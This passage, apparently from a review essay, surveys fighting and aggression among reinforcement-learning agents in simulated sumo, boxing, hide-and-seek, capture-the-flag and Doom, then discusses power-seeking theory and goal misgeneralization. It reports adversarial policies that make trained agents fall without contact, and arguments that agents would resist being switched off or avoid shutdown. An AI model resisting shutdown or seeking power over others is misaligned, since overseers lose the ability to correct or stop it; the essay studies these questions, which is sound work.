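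Agents that trained for a long time against one opponent also came to specialize in beating that opponent. Training three policies together, with each meeting the others at random, produced better humanoid wrestlers than training each alone, but made little difference for ants.

Some of what the wrestlers learned was useful outside the ring. In simulated wind, with no opponent present, a humanoid trained in sumo stayed up longer than one that had learned only to walk. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average and the walker 179. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler had evidently learned to brace itself against a push, a skill that does not depend on a tendency to attack.

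### Repeated bouts and a third fighter

Bansal and colleagues tested fixed policies. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RoboSumo, in which the same two opponents meet for several rounds and can both adjust their policies between rounds. An agent has only a few rounds of experience to learn from before its opponent changes again.

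Their method, a form of *meta-learning*, trains an agent to adapt quickly. In its simplest form, the agent updates the numbers $\theta$ that define its policy after each round:

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the negative of the reward from that round, $\nabla L$ is its gradient, and $\alpha$ here is the size of the update. Ordinary training would look for a $\theta$ that does well now. Meta-learning looks for a $\theta$ from which the updated policy $\phi$ does well in the *next* round, against an opponent that has also changed.

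The researchers then created a population of agents with different bodies, networks and ways of adapting. Over several generations, losers were removed and winners were copied. Agents with meta-learning were the fittest. In a long series of fights, adjusting to a particular rival was apparently a large advantage, in addition to being strong or well balanced.

*Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems* (Wang, Das and Millard, 2023) extends RoboSumo to three fighters. "Ant" and "Spider" could already fight each other, and the researchers trained a third agent, "Bug", to fight on Ant's side. The pair wins if Spider leaves the ring, and loses if either partner does. Bug is the weakest of the three, but the pair's combined force limit is 73% higher than Spider's.

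At each step, Bug earned reward for moving towards Spider, for driving Spider back and for its partner's advance, with a penalty meant to stop it standing still. A win added 500 points, a defeat took away 400, and a draw, when time ran out, added nothing. If only the result counted, Bug would need a 44% chance of winning to prefer a decisive fight to a draw, but the rewards for movement pushed it to engage anyway.

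After training, the pair's average score stayed between 0.15 and 0.47, counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a timeout as 0. Its win rate was therefore 15 to 47 percentage points higher than its loss rate, which would mean winning 57–74% of matches if none had timed out.

Wang and colleagues take the rise from a negative to a positive score as evidence that Bug learned to cooperate. But some of the improvement may have come from Bug simply learning to stay in the ring, since Spider can win by pushing it out. Comparing the trained pair with Ant fighting alone would show how much Bug contributed. The researchers plan a version in which three agents choose their own allies and fight until one remains, a physical counterpart to the truel.

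### Beating an opponent without touching it

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Policies* that an agent may win most of its fights because it has learned to confuse its opponents, not because it is stronger or more skilled.

Gleave and colleagues trained a new opponent, the attacker, against each of the policies that Bansal and colleagues had released, keeping those policies fixed. The attacker could not see inside its victim's network, and it could change what the victim observed only by moving its own body. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

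In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. The new blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether seeing the blocker caused the runner's losses, Gleave and colleagues fed the runner a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's actual position. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, but its losses to the ordinary blocker rose from 47% to 78%. The runner had learned to use what it saw of its opponent, which helped against normal play but also let the adversarial blocker make it fall.

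The attacker had found particular positions that disrupted the victim's control of its own body. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, because an opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo.

This tactic was possible because Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner as a win for the blocker. Bansal and colleagues had given a fallen blocker no points for stopping the runner. Under their rewards, the blocker on the ground would average about −140 points, because it would still lose 1,000 for each failure. The ordinary blocker could average as much as −60 if it was always standing when it succeeded. The new tactic wins more games, but the original training might well have produced the ordinary one instead.

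In sumo, an agent that lies down loses at once, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of matches. Against two other victims, kneeling won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best ordinary opponents won. The experiment also used a modified draw rule, which let a fighter win even if its opponent fell before any contact. Under the original rule, both fighters would have lost 1,000 points for such a fall.

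The attack worked less well in sumo between ants, where the victim observes fewer details of its opponent's position. Gleave and colleagues conclude that a policy is easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of what it observes. But observing few details does not reliably protect a policy. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that policies remained vulnerable in simple settings where they could observe the whole state of the environment.

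Victims could learn to resist a particular attacker. After further training against the blocker that had confused it, the runner lost only about 10% of games to that blocker. But a newly trained attacker then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original. Confusion no longer worked, so the new attacker had to make contact, lying in the runner's way and tripping it. Retraining also made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker. A runner that practised only against the attacker forgot how to deal with the ordinary blocker, and one that practised against both lost to the ordinary blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%.

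As with the overfitted entries in the IJCAI contest, a high win rate against familiar opponents did not mean that these policies were hard to beat.

### Shutting opponents out

An agent can also defeat an opponent by taking away its tools. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation. At each step, every hider earns 1 point if all hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them, while seekers get the opposite. Neither team earns points for touching objects or opponents, and agents cannot injure each other.

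Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so a lock can last until the episode ends. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each episode, which gives the hiders 96 of the 240 steps to prepare.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began moving boxes together and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building the shelter.

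By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned a strategy that Baker and colleagues had not expected. They used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along even when standing on the object it held. The hiders responded by locking every box they could before building.

Locking a ramp partly disables a seeker, which can still move but loses one of its options. The effect lasts because seekers cannot undo the locks. If they could, locking would only delay them, and hiders might have had to guard the ramps instead. Hiders also need enough time to secure their shelters. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Smaller teams often ran out of time, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had found this defence.

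Hide-and-seek shows that competition can lead agents to restrict their opponents without any reward for doing so. The agents had no violent option, so the result is not evidence that they prefer barriers to violence.

### Boxing robots

Boxing simulations reward fighters for landing blows. Won, Gopinath and Hodgins trained simulated athletes to box and fence in 2021. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) adapts their reward for a match between two simulated Unitree G1s, a commercial humanoid robot. Blows to the torso or head take away hit points, and the fighter with more left when time runs out wins. Under this rule, a fighter that is ahead can win by keeping its distance, which is not possible in sumo.

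*RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of robot in stages. The robot first learned to copy about 14 minutes of movement recorded from professional boxers. *RoboStriker* then compressed these movements into a code of 32 numbers, so that a policy could choose a punch or a step without working out each of 29 joint positions. The policy then practised against a stationary opponent before fighting opponents that were also learning.

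The rewards in the final stage strongly favour attacking:

| Event | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|
| Landing a valid punch | +50 |
| Taking a punch | −8 |
| Difference between the force on the opponent's torso and on one's own | +0.3 per unit of force |
| Opponent going down | +0.3 |
| Going down oneself | −0.3 |

Smaller rewards encourage a fighter to face its opponent, approach it and punch towards it. The fighters' rewards don't add up to zero, although the researchers describe the bout as a zero-sum game. If both robots land an equally hard punch, each gains 42 points. A robot can take six punches for every one it lands and still gain slightly more points than it loses. As in MAgent's battles, both sides earn more by fighting than by staying apart.

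A knockdown earns very little reward in comparison. If training bouts end when a robot falls, as the test bouts do, a robot might earn more by keeping its opponent upright and continuing to hit it. The predators that held their prey instead of killing it had a similar incentive.

Yin and colleagues found that simpler rewards for contact often led robots to push, lean on or bump into the opponent rather than punch. They therefore counted a punch as valid only if the fist made contact, applied force to the opponent's torso, and moved quickly relative to the attacker's own body. They also measured how much of the bout a robot spent within striking range and facing its opponent, with more time counted as better. A robot that avoids fighting therefore scores poorly, and the score can't show whether it prefers to keep away.

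A later version of *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 20 rounds of 4,096 simulated bouts for each pairing. The full method won 76% of bouts against agents that had trained only against their opponent's newest version. It won every bout against agents that controlled the 29 joints directly, and 92.5% when those agents also earned reward for moving like the recorded boxers. About 69% of its punches landed, compared with 14% and 29% for the two kinds of direct control.

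A robot loses as soon as any part of it other than its feet touches the ground, so the win rates depend on balance as well as punching. The agents with direct joint control had severe trouble keeping their balance, and some of them probably lost by falling over on their own. The share of punches that landed is better evidence that the full method produced better boxers.

None of the rewards listed in January limits how hard a robot may hit, and the force term always gives more reward for a harder blow. A separate reward for moving like the recorded boxers, and the restriction to movements learned from them, probably rule out some wild swings, but neither sets a maximum force. The boxing reward in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* penalizes force only in collisions between parts of the robot's own body. Bansal and colleagues' small penalty for hard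 impacts disappeared along with the rest of the early movement reward.

Yin and colleagues also ran their policies on two real G1 robots, using the robots' own processors. Cameras tracked markers on each robot's pelvis so that each could locate the other. Both robots began in a stiff standing position before switching to boxing, to avoid sudden jerks. During training, the researchers had varied friction and joint settings and randomly pushed the simulated robots to prepare the policies for differences between the simulation and the real robots.

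The paper's photographs of the robots exchanging punches are evidence that the policies can keep a real robot upright while it boxes. They don't establish that the tactics that won in simulation also win on real machines, and the paper gives no win rates or impact forces for the real bouts.

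## Tagging and base camping in capture-the-flag

In capture-the-flag, a team scores only by capturing flags, so tagging an opponent adds nothing to its score. The agents that Jaderberg and colleagues trained in 2018 still became faster and more accurate shots than the people they played against.

### What a tag does

Each team's base holds its flag and the points where its players enter the game. To score, a player touches the opposing flag, carries it back to base and runs into its own flag, which must be there at the time. Every match uses a newly generated map, either an indoor maze of rooms and corridors or hilly open ground, so agents cannot memorise good places to wait.

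A tagged player returns to its base after a delay, but the researchers do not give its length. If the player was carrying a flag, the flag drops where the player was tagged. A player from the team that owns the flag can send it home by touching it, while an opponent can pick it up and keep carrying it.

The effect of a tag depends on where the tagged player is and whether it is carrying a flag. A defender tagged in its own base loses only the time it waits to respawn, while an attacker tagged just short of the flag also loses the time it spent crossing the map. Tagging a flag carrier can prevent a capture and may let the shooter's own team score once its flag is back in place.

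### Rewards that evolve towards winning

Each agent makes 15 decisions per second, or 4,500 in a match, and the discount factor is 0.99. One minute before the end, the reward for winning is 900 steps away, so it is discounted to about 0.01% of its value. This is probably one reason agents rewarded only for the match result learned nothing.

Jaderberg and colleagues solved the problem by training on two levels. At the inner level, reinforcement learning maximises an agent's private rewards for 13 kinds of game event. At the outer level, an evolutionary process adjusts the size of those rewards so that the agent's team wins more often:

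$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = P(\text{team wins})$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$, and $w$ converts it into a reward. The table lists the main events with their standard *Quake* points, which the researchers used to train agents for comparison.

| Event | Standard points | Sign of the starting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing a flag | 6 | + |
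| Teammate captures a flag | 5 | + |
| Picking up the opponents' flag | 1 | + |
| Returning one's own flag | 1 | + |
| Tagging a flag carrier | 2 | + |
| Tagging any other opponent | 1 | + |
| Being tagged | 0 | − |
| Opponents pick up a flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents capture a flag | 0 | − |

Under the standard points, a capture earns six times as much as an ordinary tag, but discounting reduces the value of later rewards. A capture 178 steps away, or about 12 seconds, is worth only 1 point now, the same as an immediate tag. An agent that has to choose should therefore prefer an immediate tag to any capture further off than that.

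The scoring system also rewards poor defence. An agent earns 1 point for tagging an attacker before the attacker takes the flag. If it lets the attacker take the flag first, it can earn 2 points for the tag and 1 more for returning the flag. The researchers do not report whether any agents learned to do this.

The evolving rewards start at random sizes between 0.1 and 10, with the signs in the table, so on average a tag initially earns as much reward as a capture. Unlike the standard points, the starting rewards also penalise an agent for being tagged, so tagging an opponent and being tagged in return brings no gain on average.

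When the outer process replaces a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one, the copy inherits the stronger agent's rewards as well as its network. Each inherited reward then has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent plays at least 1,000 games before it can change again.

Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opposing team both doubled. These sizes are relative, and the researchers trace only three of the 13 rewards over training, so readers cannot work out how many tags a capture was worth by the end.

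A larger reward for tagging may have helped agents win, because it gives them immediate credit for an action whose benefit comes much later. But the reward may also have grown by chance. Four increases of 20% would double it, and an agent's rewards spread along with its network even if they didn't help it succeed. Over 450,000 training games, a reward with no effect on winning would have up to roughly a one-in-ten chance of doubling.

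The evidence that the evolved rewards were useful as a whole is stronger. Jaderberg and colleagues trained two sets of agents that differed only in whether their rewards evolved or followed the standard points. They tested pairs of agents in a version of the game without opponents. Pairs with evolved rewards captured 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for pairs trained on standard points. Evolving the rewards evidently made agents better at the main objective, regardless of its effect on their shooting.

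### Faster and more accurate than people

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the agents' shooting with that of 40 people who had experience of first-person games.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Tag attempts that succeed | 80% | 48% |
| Time from seeing an opponent to attempting a tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Time from seeing an opponent to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of tags made at long range (over 5 map units) | 0.5% | 17% |

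The agents had the advantage at close range, and the response times cover only opponents within 1.5 map units. At long range, the agents were limited by what they could see and how finely they could aim. They saw an image of 84 × 84 pixels and could turn or tilt their view only in fixed steps, while people had a sharper picture and finer controls. Keeping far from an opponent was therefore a fairly good defence for these agents.

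Shooting skill helped the agents win but does not fully explain their success. When the researchers discarded some of the agents' successful tags, lowering accuracy from 80% to 40%, their win rate against scripted opponents of medium skill fell from 100% to 90%. At human accuracy, the agents still won more often than humans did, although their average lead in flags was about the same as the humans'. Slowing their successful tags to 375 ms made no difference, but at 448 ms they won 85% of matches. The agents did not retrain under these limits, so they might have done better with practice.

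In the version of *Capture the Flag* published in *Science*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) reported a more demanding test with new agents that saw everything 267 ms late. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players 12%. The delayed agents made about as many tags per game as the humans but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Their advantage must therefore have come mainly from how they moved and handled the flag, and perhaps from choosing more useful moments to tag.

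Humans did best against the agents by avoiding them. Two professional game testers played as a team against a fixed pair of the original agents. On one complicated map, they drew plans, studied the routes the agents preferred and learned to carry flags home by other routes. After six hours, they were winning consistently. When the map changed every game, they could not prepare like this and won only 25% of matches. The agents had practised against each other, so they may have met few opponents that deliberately avoided them.

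### Waiting for the flag

To find out how tactics changed, Jaderberg and colleagues divided matches into two-second pieces and had a program sort them into 32 groups of similar behaviour. The groups included defending the home base, following a teammate and "opponent base camping".

In capture-the-flag, a camping agent waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, whereas "camping" in shooting games often means waiting in one place to ambush people. The flag is missing while a teammate carries it home, and reappears when the teammate captures it or an opponent returns it. An agent already in the base can pick it up immediately, without first crossing the map.

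Tagged opponents also return to that base, so a camping agent is well placed to tag them as they arrive. The researchers do not report how often this happened. They describe the agents as waiting for the flag, but camping could also have helped agents keep defenders out of play, at the risk of being tagged themselves.

The matches without opponents give some support to the first explanation. Only agents with a two-speed network, in which one part updates at every step and another less often, learned to camp. Without opponents, pairs of these agents captured 37 flags per match, compared with 23 for pairs without the slower part. The researchers attribute the extra flags to better coordination. If that meant one agent waited for the flag while the other carried it home, camping was useful even when there were no opponents to shoot.

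Agents learned base camping early in training. Following a teammate became very common about midway through and then mostly disappeared, which Jaderberg and colleagues link to agents learning complementary roles. Two agents that always stay together can protect a flag carrier, but neither is left to defend their own base or wait at the opponent's base for the next flag.

Agents defended their home base more often again towards the end, as the penalty for opposing captures grew. The penalty may have caused the change, but opponents were also getting better at stealing flags, which would give agents more reason to stay at home. Analysis of the agents' networks suggests a similar order of learning, in which they represented useful information about the bases and the flag before information about tagging.

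### When kills are the score

Deathmatch is another common type of shooting game, with no flag, in which players score by killing each other. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes contests in which entrants' bots played deathmatch in the 1993 game *Doom*, using only the screen image and the displayed health and ammunition. A bot's score, or number of "frags", was its kills minus its deaths from its own weapon.

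This score does not count deaths at the hands of others, and in 2016 a bot that died returned to the game immediately, so dying mattered little. On a set of unfamiliar maps, the bot Arnold made 167 kills and died only five times, but it lost to IntelAct, which made 297 kills and died 83 times. Arnold died so rarely largely because its designers had programmed it to crouch and its opponents could not aim downwards.

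For 2017, the organisers banned crouching and made dead bots wait 10 seconds before respawning, partly to discourage "reckless killing". The table compares the two years on the track where the main weapon was a rocket launcher. The last three rows are calculated from the published totals and the match rules.

| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Kills | 2,836 | 2,062 |
| Suicides | 1,476 | 454 |
| Suicides as a share of deaths | 34% | 18% |
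| Kills per bot per 10-minute match | 30 | 23 |
| Kills per bot per minute in play | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Kills per match fell by a quarter in 2017 because the bots spent about 47% of each match waiting to return, even though they killed about 40% more often in the time they had left. The wait may not have encouraged killing, since the 2017 bots were also better. A fair test would run the same bots under both rules, after training them separately for each.

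The 10-second wait after a death was probably too short to make caution worthwhile. Marvin, the 2017 winner on this track, scored 3.8 frags per minute in play, so it missed out on about 0.64 frags during each wait. Trading its life for one kill therefore still left it about 0.36 frags ahead. Staying alive did help, though. Marvin took more hits than any other bot but died least often, because it collected many more health kits and pieces of armour. It beat the runner-up by only three frags.

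There were 1,476 suicides in 2016, so not every death should be read as the result of a fight. One bot, Ivomi, accounted for 727 of them. Rockets damage everyone near the point of impact, including the shooter, and bots often fired at nearby walls. In 2017, only 35–64% of each bot's attacks on this track came when another player was visible, whereas people rarely fire without seeing an enemy. Counting shots would have overstated how aggressive these bots were, and some of them were mainly confused.

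The bots also waited differently from the capture-the-flag agents. On the larger maps of 2016, they often circled in one place until a target appeared. They seldom chased opponents that left their view, which Wydmuch and colleagues attribute to a lack of memory. A bot that breaks off a fight because it forgets its opponent has not necessarily learned to avoid fighting.

The designers and entrants of both contests rewarded combat directly. Arnold's aiming network, for example, received a reward for kills and a penalty for losing health or ammunition. The bots were still weaker than people, and one of the organisers could consistently beat all of them.

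### Shooter-playing agents since then

Later work often uses "deathmatch" for a different task. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes *Doom* experiments in which a single agent earns reward for killing a constant supply of the game's own monsters. The agent can learn to aim and collect ammunition, but the monsters do not learn to dodge or keep away.

DeepMind's later agents still tagged opponents to achieve other goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, shows a game in which players earn reward for bringing an opponent's cube to their own. In one example, a player scores this way, and its opponent then tags it and takes the cube back.

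Studies from 2025 and 2026 have added little about when learning agents choose to fight. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still names F1, the bot that won the 2016 rocket-launcher track, as a notable deathmatch agent. *Do We Need Transformers to Play FPS Video Games?* (2025) is about learning methods, and notes that two of them had not been tried in *Doom* tasks that require killing enemies. *ROAR* (2026) is a benchmark for large multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in real-time multiplayer shooters. These models already have general training before they play, so their willingness to shoot need not come from rewards in the game.

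The scoring in *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game* (2025) gives more weight to self-protection than the *Doom* contests did. An agent wins by hitting its enemy three times before it takes three hits. It cannot win by trading hits one for one, whereas a *Doom* bot that died once for every kill could still finish with a high score.

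## Means to an end or aggressive disposition

Most of the experiments so far compare agents trained under different rules. These comparisons show that training tends to produce more attacks where attacking benefits the agent, but they don't show what a trained agent would do if attacking stopped benefiting it.

On the *instrumental* reading, agents attack because it brings them food, safety or points, and they would stop if it didn't. On the *disposition* reading, training leaves a tendency to attack that persists even when attacking is no longer useful. The two readings can both fit the same account of how the fighting started, but they differ on what remains in the network afterwards.

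### Why many goals could favour fighting

The strongest support for the instrumental reading is a general argument about AI systems. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition, unless designers counteract them. A robot built only to play chess can't win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

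*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the argument to resources that others hold, claiming that systems will be motivated to obtain them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Since that list includes trade, the argument predicts killing only where it is the best method available. Under the rules of the 2019 Neural MMO, agents could only move and attack, so they had no peaceful way to get another agent's food.

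Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into theorems. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the best return the agent could get from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a neighboring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

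The theorems rest on a counting argument. Suppose an agent can end up dead, or alive in one of two places, and these three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step in some order. Death is the best outcome in only two of the six possible orders. With $n$ places to live, it is best in $1/(n+1)$ of the orders. Turner and colleagues apply this argument to Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but varying the scoring rule. Under most scoring rules, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids immediate death, because staying alive leaves many more outcomes open.

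So nearly any reward gives an agent a reason not to get killed, and perhaps a reason to remove a rival that might kill it, though the theorems do not establish the second reason. An agent can also survive by running away, and a kill can reduce the killer's own options. In Fanti's "pacifist" games, the first death ended the episode, so killing the rival left neither agent any further options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that policies optimal over the long term tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others.

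### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Simulated fighters usually see only their surroundings, and their policies are rarely optimal. The claim about "most reward functions" also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers choose rewards deliberately.

Later work removes some of these limits. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the results to decision-makers that need not be optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that picks up a goal during training and then faces a choice about shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. They assume that its goal is a random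 draw from all the goals that fit its behaviour in training. The share of those goals that favour avoiding shutdown is then at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of states that the agent can reach and keep revisiting, with a discounted number of visits above 1. If the agent can stay in a state forever, that state counts as long as the agent can get there within about 460 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, or about 60 steps at 0.95. Nine such states would make the share at least 90%.

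Krakovna and Kramar list several other assumptions that this result depends on. The agent must learn a goal, rewards can't be negative, and no state from training may be reachable from the new situation. The last condition excludes a fighter that returns to the arena where it trained, which is the usual case in these experiments.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting argument. An agent acts on the values it has, so knowing that most rearrangements of those values would favour survival isn't enough to predict what it will do. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would favour entering it. Either designers could neutralise dangerous agents this easily, or the number of available states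 is a poor guide to behaviour.

Thorstad's other objection is weaker in these simulations. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also value other things. A Neural MMO agent rewarded only for staying alive has no such competing value, because its reward does not depend on what happens to its victim.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that the general claim is partly true, but finds that it often predicts little, because in many situations no option clearly brings more power than another. It should predict more when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with only one rival for an isolated food supply is roughly in that position, whereas an agent among 128 gains little power by killing one neighbour.

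### How a useful attack could become a habit

The case for an aggressive disposition begins with how these agents store what they learn. A Q-learning agent stores one number for the value of firing in a given situation, but no record of why firing was worthwhile. If firing stops being beneficial but the situation looks the same to the agent, that number doesn't change until new experience corrects it.

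For example, an agent might value firing at 8 and walking to an apple at 5.2. The rules then change so that firing is worth 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, each shot closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the agent's estimate and the new value, so the agent needs 12 shots before it values firing less than walking. If its training has ended, it will keep firing indefinitely. In most of these simulations, only the training algorithm receives the reward, so a fixed policy can't respond to a change in it.

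There is good evidence from other games that trained agents can carry the wrong goal into a new setting, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. Krakovna and Kramar describe CoinRun, a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Thorstad recounts another case, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

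A fighting agent could likewise learn to pursue hits for their own sake rather than as a means to victory, much as an agent can learn to pursue keys rather than the chests they open. The risk seems higher when hits earn reward directly, as in MAgent's battles or under the evolved rewards in capture-the-flag. An agent trained on such rewards might keep shooting in a match where shooting no longer helped its team win.

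Thorstad replies that misgeneralization should become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments, and that many of the known examples depend on very simple systems. That may be right, but misgeneralization remains a concern here because most of the fighters in these simulations are simple systems that trained in one kind of world.

### Four tests

Four experiments could help to separate the two readings. In each, the policy stays fixed while the experimenter changes the world around it.

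| Test | Instrumental reading predicts | Disposition reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the benefit of attacking | Attacks stop, if the agent can tell that the benefit has gone | Attacks continue |
| Make attacks costly | Attacks stop once the cost exceeds the benefit | Attacks continue at a loss |
| Offer an equally good peaceful route | No preference, and a switch to peace as soon as it pays slightly more | Attacks continue even when peace pays somewhat more |
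| Place the agent beside a harmless stranger | The agent ignores it | The agent attacks it |

The condition in the first row is important because a fixed policy would not respond immediately to a hidden change. If experimenters secretly turned off food transfer in Neural MMO, the agent would keep attacking whether its attacks were a means to get food or the result of an aggressive disposition, at least until its food readings revealed the change. A fairer test would use a condition the agent can observe and has encountered in training, such as already having full food and water.

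The second test has the same problem, so the penalty for attacking should also be visible, such as a drop in the attacker's health after each attack. A penalty also helps if the agent is still learning, because an attack that only wastes one step reduces the agent's future reward by about 1% at a discount factor of 0.99. Training would remove a habit of such attacks slowly, so its persistence would be weak evidence of an aggressive disposition.

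For the third test, the experimenter could vary the reward for the peaceful route. If an agent that earns 10 points from attacking switches only when the peaceful route gives 13, the extra 3 points measure the strength of its tendency to attack. The agent must have practised both routes beforehand, or it may attack only because it never learned the peaceful one.

The stranger in the fourth test should carry no loot, eat nothing and never attack. But if every other agent in training was a competitor, the agent had no chance to learn that some are harmless. Supporters of the instrumental reading can reasonably say that an agent that attacks the stranger has mistaken it for a competitor. Supporters of the disposition reading can answer that attacking anything that looks like a rival, whether or not the agent gains from it, is exactly what they mean by an aggressive disposition. Including some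 visibly marked harmless neighbours in training would help settle this by giving the agent a chance to learn the difference.

The test also needs a baseline for accidental attacks, because agents that sometimes act at random, as they do in Gathering, will occasionally fire by chance.

### What the existing experiments can settle

Several studies fit the view that agents learn during training to attack as a means to an end. Agents learned to attack less while apples were plentiful in the commons game, when a death ended the episode in Fanti's simulation, when dying carried a larger penalty in Erickson's, and when attacks were weaker in Bejjani and colleagues' simulated worlds.

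In all of these cases, though, the agents learned or evolved under the new conditions. The results show that training can reduce aggression that doesn't benefit the agents, but not that an already trained agent would have stopped without further training, so they are all consistent with the disposition reading.

Gleave and colleagues came closer to a proper test because they kept their victims' policies fixed. The sumo wrestler that fell over while trying to tackle a kneeling opponent kept attacking, even though this now badly hurt its chances of winning. But a successful tackle would still have won the match, so the wrestler was failing at something it had been trained to do. It kept a habit that was no longer useful, which is not clear evidence of an aggressive disposition.

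Jaderberg and colleagues also changed the rules for fixed agents by making tagging less accurate, but they reported how well the agents still played. Counting how often the agents still tried to tag, and comparing that with what they could gain by doing something else, would be directly relevant to the second test.

Peaceful habits can also persist, which may be why the Neural MMO agents trained only to forage lost to those trained with combat. If a fixed policy keeps whatever it learned, agents trained in a peaceful world should be too trusting, just as agents trained in a violent one may be too aggressive.

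Nobody seems to have run any of the four tests, with the controls described above, on agents that learned to fight. The examples of misgeneralization make a lasting tendency to attack plausible, but the agents in those games pursued coins, keys and trees, and had no opponents to hurt.

### Spite, and what looks like it

An agent could keep attacking without being spiteful, because it may not care what happens to its victims. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Such an agent would accept a loss to make another agent worse off. For example, it would do so to spoil a rival's food from a distance, while an agent that had only come to value hits would ignore the chance.

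Many contests reward players for harming rivals, even if the players have no spite. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that when only rank counts, a player should sometimes sacrifice points to hurt an opponent. For example, a player with 50 points might be able to give up 1 point to make the leader, who has 55, lose 10. This would be a loss if points were the reward, but it helps when only rank counts, because the player moves from second place to first, by 49 points to 45.

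The incentive is strongest between two players, because one's gain is the other's loss. In a free-for-all of 16 teams, a randomly chosen victim has only a 1 in 15 chance of being the attacker's closest rival. But Oesterheld notes that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their encounters are effectively zero-sum no matter how many others take part.

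An experimenter can tell rank-seeking from spite by arranging a contest so that harming an opponent can't improve an agent's own rank. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, having each entrant play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own. A rank-seeker that understood this scoring would stop sacrificing its own score to harm opponents, while a spiteful agent would continue. The IJCAI contest had a similar structure in the stages where entrants fought the organisers' own agents, since they did not compete with those agents for rank.

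A fixed policy may not adapt to the new scoring, so here too the agents would first have to train on both kinds of contest.

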